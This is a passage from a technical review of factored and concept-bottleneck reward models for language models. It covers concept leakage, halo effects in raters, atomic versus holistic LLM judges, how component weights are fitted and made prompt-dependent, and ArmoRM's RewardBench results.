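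Feature traces have drawbacks. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) points out that the person has to put the robot into bad or unsafe positions to show where a feature is strong. Some traces are also ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that none of the four models they tested learned from such traces that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the robot's movement fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models, which used hand-built descriptions of where the arm was relative to each object, learned approximately the right feature. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is not yet clear how well other people would do this.

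### Concept bottlenecks as reward models

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) apply the design to chat responses. Their Concept Bottleneck Reward Models use ten concepts: the components of HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, plus safety and readability. The reward is the usual weighted sum w(x) · c(x, y), with weights that depend on the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model converts the text into an embedding. One small network predicts the concept scores from it, and another sets the weights. The team trains both networks jointly, with equal weight on the concept labels and the overall preferences.

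Each concept score is a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², so the model also estimates how uncertain the score is. When it compares two responses A and B on concept k, the means subtract and the variances add:

Δc_k ~ N(μ_k(A) − μ_k(B), σ_k²(A) + σ_k²(B))

The concept labels are comparisons too. They record which of the two responses is more honest, for example, or more readable.

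Labeling every pair on all ten concepts is expensive, so the method chooses which labels to buy. In each round it picks a batch of questions, each about one concept in one pair of responses, adds the answers to its training data and retrains. It picks the questions with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for a 50–50 prediction. The averages are over versions of the model that are plausible given the data so far. Suppose one version gives response A a 90 percent chance of being more honest and another gives it 10 percent. Their average is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, so the question is worth asking. If both versions predict 50 percent, the gain is zero. The responses may be equally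 honest, and one more label would do little to improve the model.

The earlier *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) chose questions in a similar way, but for a finished model rather than for training. Its method asks a person about the concepts that are most uncertain and most influence the answer, after subtracting a penalty for labeling effort. For chest x-rays, experts helped set the effort at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard a finding is to label. Five questions improved accuracy by 5 to 10 percent over competing methods. Laguna and colleagues adapted this rule for training, and it came second to expected information gain. Choosing the concept scores with the highest variance made little difference.

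Choosing labels by expected information gain made the concept scores more accurate for a given number of labels than choosing them at random did. The model's accuracy at predicting which response was better overall was about the same with both methods.

Laguna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, instead of people to judge each pair on all ten concepts. They computed the overall preference as a weighted sum of those judgments, so a factored reward was certain to suit the data, as in Bobu and colleagues' robot experiments. The results show that their model can learn GPT-4o's concepts efficiently, but they cannot show whether the ten concepts explain what people prefer.

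The advantage also disappeared when Laguna and colleagues took the embeddings from Llama 3. These embeddings already correlated strongly with the concepts, and additional concept labels brought little or no improvement. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 was trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. If other newer models represent such concepts well without training on that dataset, developers may need fewer concept labels than the Llama 2 results suggest.

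### From images and robots to language

The structure carries over to language with little change, since Laguna and colleagues' reward model is a joint concept bottleneck with a prompt-dependent f. The explanation for the bird backgrounds may also apply to text, with length as a kind of background. A predictor for factual accuracy gains less from using length as a clue than an end-to-end reward model does, provided that its training examples include short accurate responses and long inaccurate ones. A developer could also adapt Ngui and colleagues' method to text by changing one fact in a response and leaving everything else alone, so that only accuracy can explain the difference in the labels. This is easier than with a robot, because producing a bad example doesn't require putting an arm in danger.

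The preference concepts do not match the x-ray concepts as well. Whether an x-ray shows a bone spur is a narrower question than how severe the arthritis is, and a second radiologist can check the answer. Helpfulness, one of Laguna and colleagues' ten concepts, is nearly the same as overall preference, so a predictor trained on helpfulness labels has to learn most of what an end-to-end reward model learns, and it runs the same risk of learning to favor length or flattery. Narrower components such as "cites a source for each claim" would be more like the x-ray concepts. There is also no agreed standard for combining components into an overall preference, whereas there is one for combining x-ray findings into a grade. In this respect preferences are more like bird identification, where the bottleneck reduced accuracy.

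Optimizing a policy against the concept predictors changes its responses, so the predictors soon have to score responses unlike those they were trained on. The image experiments do not have this problem, because an x-ray stays the same whichever model grades it.

### What concept labels cost

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that labeling m concepts costs about m times as much as labeling one. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model needed only a quarter as many x-rays as the end-to-end model, but each x-ray had 11 labels (10 concepts and a grade) instead of 1, so it used 2.75 times as many labels in total. That can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new x-ray means another patient and a radiologist who is already looking at the image can add a few findings with little extra work. For chat responses, however, a language model can produce another response for almost nothing, and the human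 labels are the expensive part.

Labels are expensive, so developers are tempted to use cheaper ones. The bird dataset originally had 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or almost 3.7 million labels, and each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues found these labels too noisy to use directly, so they gave all birds of a species the attributes that most of its photographs had, and dropped attributes that fewer than ten species shared. Chat responses can't be grouped this way, so a developer would need several people to label each response instead. Rare concepts can also have too few examples to learn from. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of 18 findings for this reason, because at least 95 percent of the images lacked them. A predictor for a rare fault, such as an invented citation, would need a training set with many examples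 of it added deliberately.

Noisy concept labels can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the cleaned bird labels before training. Accuracy on species fell from 74.3 to 50.4 percent with 20 percent of the labels flipped, and to 4.0 percent with 40 percent flipped. Even at 40 percent, the model predicted 85.4 percent of the concepts correctly, compared with 96.5 percent for clean labels. This average concealed the problem, because most of the errors fell on about a quarter of the concepts, usually the ones that mattered most for identifying a species. A developer who checks a factored reward should therefore look at the accuracy of each component, especially those with large weights. Correcting every concept by hand in the model trained with 40 percent flipped raised species accuracy to only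 53.1 percent, because the label predictor had also learned from the noisy labels. Random flips are a harsh test, however, and real annotators make more systematic mistakes.

Most work on text avoids human concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues listed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Only one of the ten is text, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) found only a few concept bottleneck models for language, including one that uses GPT-4 to infer the concepts without human labels. In many newer systems, according to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a language model also proposes the list of concepts.

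Machine labels are cheap, but using them can remove one of the main benefits of the design, which is that correcting the concepts improves accuracy. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 77.6 to 85.7 percent when the concept labels were right. When CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplied the labels, the same corrections reduced accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 percent. The model that predicts the final label from the concept scores had come to depend on leakage, which is information in a concept score that the concept's name does not cover, and the corrections erased it. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets. CLIP dates from 2021, and current models would label the images better.

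A less drastic response is to keep the machine labels and record how reliable each one is. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) estimate the uncertainty of each label that a language model provides, so that training can treat doubtful labels differently from reliable ones. A developer could also use these estimates to pay for human review of only the labels that are likely to be wrong.

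## Whether a component score measures what its name says

In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, correcting the concepts made one model less accurate because its final prediction relied on extra information in the concept scores, known as leakage. A factored reward can have the same problem. If its clarity score also contains information about length, a developer who sees a weight of 2 on clarity will misinterpret it, because part of that weight is on length.

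### What counts as leakage

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how many bits of uncertainty about B disappear when A is known. A concept score Ĉ leaks information about the final label Y when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept. The right side is usually above zero, since clear answers do tend to be better liked. Leakage is the excess on the left.

Suppose that the four kinds of response below are equally common, and that readers approve of any response that is clear or long.

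| Response | True clarity | Clarity score | Readers approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and long | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Clear and short | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Unclear and long | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Unclear and short | 0 | 0.1 | No |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the score identifies every clear response correctly, so it passes an accuracy check. But with a cutoff of 0.25, it also predicts approval perfectly, which true clarity cannot do. The score provides 0.81 bits of information about approval and true clarity provides 0.31. The other 0.5 bits come from length. If a reviewer correctly lowers the third score from 0.4 to 0, the prediction changes from approval to disapproval and becomes wrong.

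Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call this concepts-task leakage. They distinguish it from interconcept leakage, in which the score for one concept contains more information about another concept than it should. In the example, the clarity score completely reveals length, even though true clarity contains no information about it. A developer who adds a length component with a negative weight would then penalize length through that component while still rewarding it through the clarity score.

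### How researchers found it

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. One finding, such as a bone spur, should not be enough to grade arthritis well. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The single score must have contained much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after.

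Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate the parts of an image that affect a score. The score for a bird's wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg color did not depend on the legs. This happened even when they trained the concept predictor separately from the label predictor. The saliency maps are weaker evidence than the x-ray errors, because they suspect such methods may be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks.

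In the one-concept x-ray test, separately trained concept scores did little better than the true concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in the same year that separately trained scores can still leak information. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), they showed that a label predictor can exploit the extra information in a continuous score, such as a probability. For example, a clarity predictor that never sees the approval labels may still score long unclear answers slightly higher than short unclear ones, and a weighting fitted afterwards can use that difference.

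### Why the usual training permits it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, despite the name, the usual training does not ensure that only the concepts get through. The concept loss requires each score to predict its concept, but doesn't penalize the score for containing other information. In principle, one component could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss. Joint training even favors extra information if it improves the final answer.

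In a test on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images, models had to predict an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it. Two models that pass on only yes-or-no concept values were right 29.7 percent of the time, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model was always right. The ordinary model's scores also contained information about the orientation of the scene, which the task didn't require.

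Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty for anything in a score that its concept does not explain. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is proportional to

γ · Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²

where z_j is the score for concept j, and the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Every image with black wings is pulled toward the same score for black wings, which leaves less room to encode anything else. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty.

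With a strong penalty, accuracy on Shapes3D fell to 30.1 percent, about the same as for the yes-or-no models. A weak penalty removed most of the measured leakage but left accuracy at 100 percent, so a small amount of leakage may be enough to determine the answer. On bird photographs with only some of the attributes listed, a strong penalty reduced species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent, but concept accuracy only from 96.3 to 95.8 percent. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost under a strong penalty should not count against the method, because it came from information outside the concepts.

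### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the definition into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the excess information by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the final label:

leakage = max(0, (I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)) / H(Y))

For the clarity example, this is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.62. They use a similar formula for leakage between concepts. Both formulas require trusted concept labels, since the definition compares each score with the true concept.

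Ordinary accuracy can't replace these measures. In one comparison, two models of simple 3D shapes predicted every concept and every final answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 points. The models were trained the same way, except that the second put a tenth as much weight on the concept labels. Across eight datasets, models with higher concepts-task leakage tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

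Besides weak training on the concept labels, Parisini and colleagues identify three causes of leakage. One is that continuous scores can hold more information than yes-or-no labels. An incomplete list of concepts also increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. The last cause matters for factored rewards because a weighted sum is a very simple label predictor. Suppose readers value clarity only when an answer is accurate. Even weights that vary by prompt can't express this, because the value of clarity depends on how accurate the particular response is. Joint training can then reduce its loss by mixing accuracy into the clarity score.

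The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which pass on only a yes or a no. In the clarity example, rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes all the information about length. Gunjal and colleagues' yes-or-no rubric criteria are already hard concepts. However, rounding also discards legitimate information about the concept predictor's certainty, so hard models are often less accurate.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) recovers some of this accuracy by modeling which concepts tend to occur together. The model sorts images into unnamed groups, such as mostly black birds, and predicts yes-or-no concepts from both the image and the group. If a user confirms a black crown, groups with black crowns become more likely, and so do the other concepts common in those groups. On bird photographs, the model was 72.4 percent accurate, compared with 67.3 percent for an ordinary hard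 model.

A model that links concepts in this way might leak more, so Park ran a shuffled-concept test, which retrains the model after giving each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. The labels are still realistic, but they no longer describe the image. If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, both the new model and the ordinary hard model fell to 1 percent, which is chance. A label-free model, which takes continuous concept scores from CLIP, still scored 65.3 percent, about the same as with the correct labels, so its accuracy hardly depended on its concept names.

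A developer could run the same test on a reward model by shuffling the component labels between responses and retraining. Accuracy at predicting which of two responses people prefer should then fall to about 50 percent. Luo and colleagues found that random directions predicted preferences well despite having no meaning, which is a reason to expect that some reward models would fail the test.

### The case for allowing some leakage

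Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model without leakage can't use anything the list omits. The paper's example is a bird classifier with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A model with no leakage identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly, while one that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3 percent and predicted the named concepts about as well.

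The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the list omits and is separate from the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects a concept. To encourage both properties, training adds a second loss, the error in the final answer after every named concept has been set to its true value. This trains the model to use correct concepts and the extra information together.

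With this loss, correcting concepts made the 500-value model more accurate. The model also appeared to use the concepts sensibly. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 without the added loss. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections. It is weaker evidence that a person can understand the model, because 500 small weights can add up to a large influence even if none of them is in the top five. Parisini and colleagues also found that training with corrections can create a new kind of leakage. Some models represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. On two of five datasets, the list that matched the true concept contained more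 information about the final answer than the other list. Such a model can improve after a correction partly because the correction reveals the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leakage can worsen the effect of corrections on unfamiliar data, or that a model may exploit accidental patterns. He treats exploiting accidental patterns as a general problem of neural networks. Both risks are more serious for a reward than for a bird classifier, because a policy in training produces unfamiliar responses and exploits accidental patterns.

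Leakage is therefore mostly harmless when someone only needs accurate predictions on familiar data. It is also tolerable in an audit if the extra information has its own labeled term in the reward, because the auditor can then measure how much of the reward the named components leave unexplained. But leakage hidden inside a named component defeats the audit. For example, if the clarity score also rewards length, an auditor who sets the weight on length to zero would wrongly conclude that the reward ignores length.

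### When one impression colors every rating

Leakage measures depend on the concept labels being right. Those labels come from people and language models, and for both, an overall impression of an answer can affect the rating of every component. This is called the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in human raters in 1920. A reader who likes an answer's confident tone may rate the answer higher on accuracy, clarity and honesty, even though tone isn't evidence of any of them.

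When a rater's overall impression affects every component score, a reward that adds up those scores can behave much like a single overall judgment. Suppose a rater scores five unrelated qualities that vary equally, and adds the same overall impression to each score. Suppose also that this impression is unrelated to the qualities and varies as much as each of them does. Any two of the ratings then have a correlation of 0.5. If the reward adds up the five ratings with equal weights, the qualities contribute 5 units of variance and the impression contributes 5², or 25, so the impression accounts for 83 percent of the variance in the reward.

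The leakage score would not detect this problem if the same raters supplied the labels for C. Their impression is already part of I(C;Y), so a predictor that reproduces it exactly has no excess information.

Correlated ratings, like the correlations with verbosity in Wang and colleagues' reward model, are a warning sign of a halo effect but don't prove one. Some qualities do occur together, since an answer full of errors is usually unhelpful too. A developer can distinguish the two explanations by changing only one fact in an answer. If a wrong date lowers the answer's clarity rating, the raters are not judging clarity separately from accuracy.

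Researchers who use language models as judges often ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the verdict on one cannot influence the next. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three language-model judges with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. They used 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human ratings. They also tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

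The study's main findings were the same with separate and joint requests. In both cases, the decision models could often replace the language-model judges at a small fraction of the cost, and the two kinds of judge made similar mistakes. When Jev, one of the decision models, was wrong with high confidence, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their mistakes had been independent. The study was not designed to isolate the halo effect, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from separate requests. But a separate request hides only the other criteria, so the judge still reads the whole response, including the confident tone.

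The results for HelpSteer2 are a particular concern because developers train reward models on its component ratings. The three language-model judges matched the human rating exactly between 39 and 55 percent of the time, while giving every response the same rating matched it 60 percent of the time. This may be partly because the judges are consistently stricter than people, which would not affect how they rank responses. However, on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, Jev and the three language models averaged 0.66 with one another and only 0.31 with the human ratings. Averaging several judges would not remove any errors they share.

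### Splitting a judgment or making it whole

Another way to split a judgment is to break the text into separate claims and check each one. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared several versions of this method with a single judgment of the whole answer. In every version, a judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported.

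One version split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference. Another split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each claim. The whole-answer version used a short rubric that mentioned correctness and completeness, and told the judge not to split anything. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 400 answers each from ASQA, which has ambiguous questions that need several answers, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions.

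| Dataset and judge | Split the candidate | Judge the whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

On ASQA, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate than splitting the candidate answer into claims. These results include a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6. Most of the difference came from incomplete answers. Every claim in an incomplete answer may be true, so checking only those claims doesn't reveal what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognized 16 percent of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, but 87 percent when it split the reference answer, which gave it a list of what the answer should contain.

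The whole-answer rubric had an advantage because it mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not. But in a smaller test with Opus 4.6, a splitting prompt that asked for completeness was no more accurate. Splitting did better instead on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference and checking each claim is a good way to notice this. The difference was small, and it was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

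The test answers were artificial, since the supported ones were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones on ASQA used only the first half of the required answers. The test also split a single quality, support by a reference, whereas a factored reward splits overall quality into different components. The test still shows that the choice of parts can matter more than the decision to split.

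### When splitting makes a judgment more accurate

Splitting a judgment into parts helps when the parts cover everything the final label depends on, including things that may be missing from the response. RubricBench suggests the same for whole responses. GPT-5.1 gained only 3 points when it split the judgment into criteria it wrote itself, and another 28 when it used criteria written by humans.

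The parts also have to match the standard that people apply. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ones as fully supported because what they did say was correct. Under these labels, splitting the reference became the least accurate of the three methods for every judge, although the differences were only a few answers. The same method rejected most of a set of complete answers written by language models, many of which may not have covered everything in the reference. A reward built this way would push a policy to repeat the whole reference, even when the user wanted only one date.

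Finally, each part has to be easier to judge than the whole, and the errors in different parts must not all have the same cause. Whether an answer gives a particular date is much easier to judge than how correct it is on a scale from 0 to 4. Errors are more likely to share a cause when one judge scores every component, since they may all come from the judge's overall impression. Splitting can also cost more. On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28 to 29 percent more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, than judging the whole answer. Zhang therefore recommends testing a whole-answer rubric first, which a developer can do with the same human labels needed to check the components.

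## Learning how much each component counts

Most pairs of responses involve a trade-off. For example, one may be more accurate and the other clearer. Component scores describe the trade-off, and the weights determine which response gets the higher reward. A developer can set the weights by hand or learn them from people's overall choices.

### Fitting weights to choices

The standard way to learn weights is logistic regression on the differences between component scores. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected response's scores from the preferred one's, which gives a list of differences, Δ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the choice that the person made is

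P = σ(w · Δ)

The regression searches for the weights w that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. In a simple version of the search, each choice changes the weights by

step size × (1 − P) × Δ

Suppose both weights start at 1, and a reader chooses an answer that scores 0.3 higher on accuracy and 0.5 lower on clarity than the other answer. The predicted probability of this choice is σ(−0.2), or 0.45. A step of size 1 raises the accuracy weight to about 1.17 and lowers the clarity weight to about 0.73, which raises the probability to 0.50.

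Doubling every weight leaves all the predicted choices the same but makes the predictions more confident. The ratios between the weights therefore describe people's priorities, and the overall size of the weights describes how consistently people follow those priorities. If some combination of components predicts every choice in the data, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. Developers usually prevent this with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

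A weight also depends on the units of its component. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,038 votes between pairs of data analyses written by AI agents. They measured nine features, such as the number of figures and the running time, and divided the difference in each feature by its standard deviation, so that each weight shows the effect of a typical difference. They also gave each of the 12 competing models its own strength term, because a strong model may both reason better and draw more charts.

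They then fitted the features one at a time and all together. When a feature is fitted alone, its estimated effect can include the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. For example, longer runs tend to produce more words and figures. In both kinds of fit, longer running times and more figures and tables were associated with more votes. Even the joint fit shows only an association, so it does not prove that adding a chart to a report would win votes.

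### When the data cannot settle the weights

Suppose that accuracy and clarity always differ by the same amount, d, in the training pairs. Weights of 3 on accuracy and 1 on clarity give every pair a reward difference of 3d + d, or 4d. Weights of 1 and 3 also give 4d. Both sets of weights predict every choice equally well, and more pairs of the same kind will never distinguish them. They can still disagree about a new pair, such as one in which answer A leads by 0.3 on accuracy and trails by 0.5 on clarity:

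| Accuracy weight | Clarity weight | Reward of A minus reward of B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

A ridge penalty would select the last row, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares among weights that add up to 4. The answer is then unique, but the penalty determines the choice, so it isn't evidence of what people want. Testing the weights on held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the problem, because all three rows give identical predictions for those pairs.

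Components that are strongly but imperfectly correlated cause a milder version of the problem. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two components roughly triples the uncertainty in each weight compared with no correlation, and logistic regression behaves similarly. Halo effects make such correlations more likely.

If a component never differs within a pair, it has no effect on the fit, so a ridge penalty sets its weight to zero. An auditor who finds a zero weight on safety therefore needs to check whether any training pairs differed in safety. The remedy for both problems is to collect pairs in which the components conflict, such as a clear answer with an error and a correct answer that is hard to follow.

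### When adding up components makes sense

Fitting weights assumes that a weighted sum can represent people's preferences at all. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, set out at book length, gives conditions for this. Its general additive form is

v(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + … + v_n(x_n)

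where x_i is the level of component i and v_i is a curve that converts the level into value. A weighted sum of scores is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that an additive form with three or more components exists if and only if the components are mutually preferentially independent. This means that, for any group of components, the preference between two options that differ only in that group does not depend on the levels of the other components.

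Confidence and accuracy violate this condition. Many readers prefer a correct answer to be confident and a wrong one to be hesitant. An additive form can't represent both preferences with any weights or curves, because the first requires confidence to have a higher value than hesitancy and the second requires the reverse. A developer can often fix the list by replacing the component that causes the problem. Here, the developer could replace confidence with calibration, which is how well an answer's confidence matches its correctness, because better calibration is an improvement whether the answer is correct or wrong.

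Scoring each component separately and adding the scores can rank options wrongly, even when the components are independent. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times an amount that depends on yearly consumption. These preferences are independent, and adding the logarithms of the three factors ranks every option correctly because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But an analyst usually asks about one component at a time. If asked which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6, but the midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 0.447.

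The error matters because no weights can correct it. If consumption is constant, this person is indifferent between 36 years at quality 0.2, 9 years at 0.4 and 2.25 years at 0.8, because quality times the square root of years is 1.2 in each case. In a weighted sum of quality and the square root of years, the first two options are equal only if the weight on quality is 15 times the other weight, and the last two only if it is 3.75 times the other weight. A reader who thinks that a clear falsehood and an unreadable truth are both nearly useless may multiply accuracy by clarity in the same way. A developer could then add the logarithms of the scores. If one fault should disqualify an answer, the developer needs a rule that doesn't let other merits make up for it.

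Training maximizes the average reward over the responses that a policy might write, which adds a further condition. Suppose one policy gives half its patients an accurate answer with the necessary warning, and the other half an inaccurate answer without it. A second policy gives every patient either an accurate answer or the warning, but never both. If accuracy and the warning have equal weights, both policies have the same average reward, although a hospital might strongly prefer one of them. The lecture notes *DA 6. Multiattribute Utility Theory* call the condition that rules out such a preference additive independence, and describe it as a useful first approximation for complex problems.

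### Why equal weights do so well

Fitting the weights may matter less than choosing the components. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies of what he called improper linear models, whose weights are set without optimization, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the true outcome. "Modeled on people" means the researchers fitted weights to people's predictions, and the last column shows results for fitted weights tested on new cases.

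| What people predicted | People | Modeled on people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois predictors) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon predictors) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
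| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights predicted better than the people in all five studies, and better than the fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons. The random weights had the right signs, and Dawes standardized every variable first because equal weights would be meaningless otherwise.

Sample size explains part of this pattern. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 observations per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The grade studies had 90 students and 10 variables, or 9 students per variable. The psychosis study, where fitting clearly helped, had 861 patients and 11 variables, or 78 patients per variable.

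The ellipse study also shows that a weighted sum can work well even when it is the wrong formula. The experimenters defined the true value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and grayness. The effect of each variable depends on the other two, yet a simple sum had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value. According to Dawes, this happened because higher levels of each variable always predicted a higher value. The confidence example lacks this property, because more confidence makes a wrong answer worse.

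One of Dawes's examples supports scoring components separately. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information and bad at combining it.

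This suggests that the exact values of a rubric's hand-set weights often matter less than the choice of criteria and the signs of their weights. Changing Gunjal and colleagues' weight for an important criterion from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, would probably change few rankings. But a criterion's influence also depends on how much the responses vary on it. A yes-or-no criterion that half the responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 99 percent meet has a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight of 0.3 on the first therefore affects the overall ranking more than a weight of 1.0 on the second. This may be what the developer wants if failures on the second are rare but serious, since each one still lowers a response's score by a full point.

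Equal weights are also less safe when components conflict. For two standardized components with correlation ρ, the rewards computed with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a correlation of

(6 + 10ρ) / (10 + 6ρ)

The correlation between the two weighted totals is 0.85 when the correlation between the scores, ρ, is 0.5, 0.60 when ρ is 0, and only 0.14 when ρ is −0.5. Training can move a policy toward negative ρ. Once the policy has made the improvements that raise both scores, the remaining changes tend to raise one score at the expense of the other. Weights that hardly mattered for ranking the original responses may then determine what the policy learns.

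### Weights that depend on the prompt

A single set of weights cannot make safety count more for a question about poisons than for one about algebra. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with their 19-part reward model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which they built in four stages.

1. They started with an end-to-end reward model that several of them had helped to train for an earlier project, using Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They removed its final output and froze the rest, which converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features.
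2. They fitted a linear regression from these features to the 19 human-named ratings. Each rating became a weighted sum of the features. Since nothing else changed, this stage ran on an ordinary processor.
3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each component, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset.
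4. They trained a gating network, which reads the features of the prompt alone and returns 19 weights. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training used the Bradley–Terry loss on ten sets of pairwise preferences, with one extra number to set the overall scale of the reward.

The third stage's correction is necessary because the gating network in the fourth stage cannot give verbosity a negative weight, so it could not cancel a preference for length that most of the other components shared. But the correction guarantees zero correlation with verbosity only on average and only on UltraFeedback. A component may still favor longer responses on some kinds of prompt and penalize useful detail on others.

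On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to identify the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the end-to-end model that supplied its features scored 83.6. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The gain over the end-to-end model was uneven:

| Category | End-to-end model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
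| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

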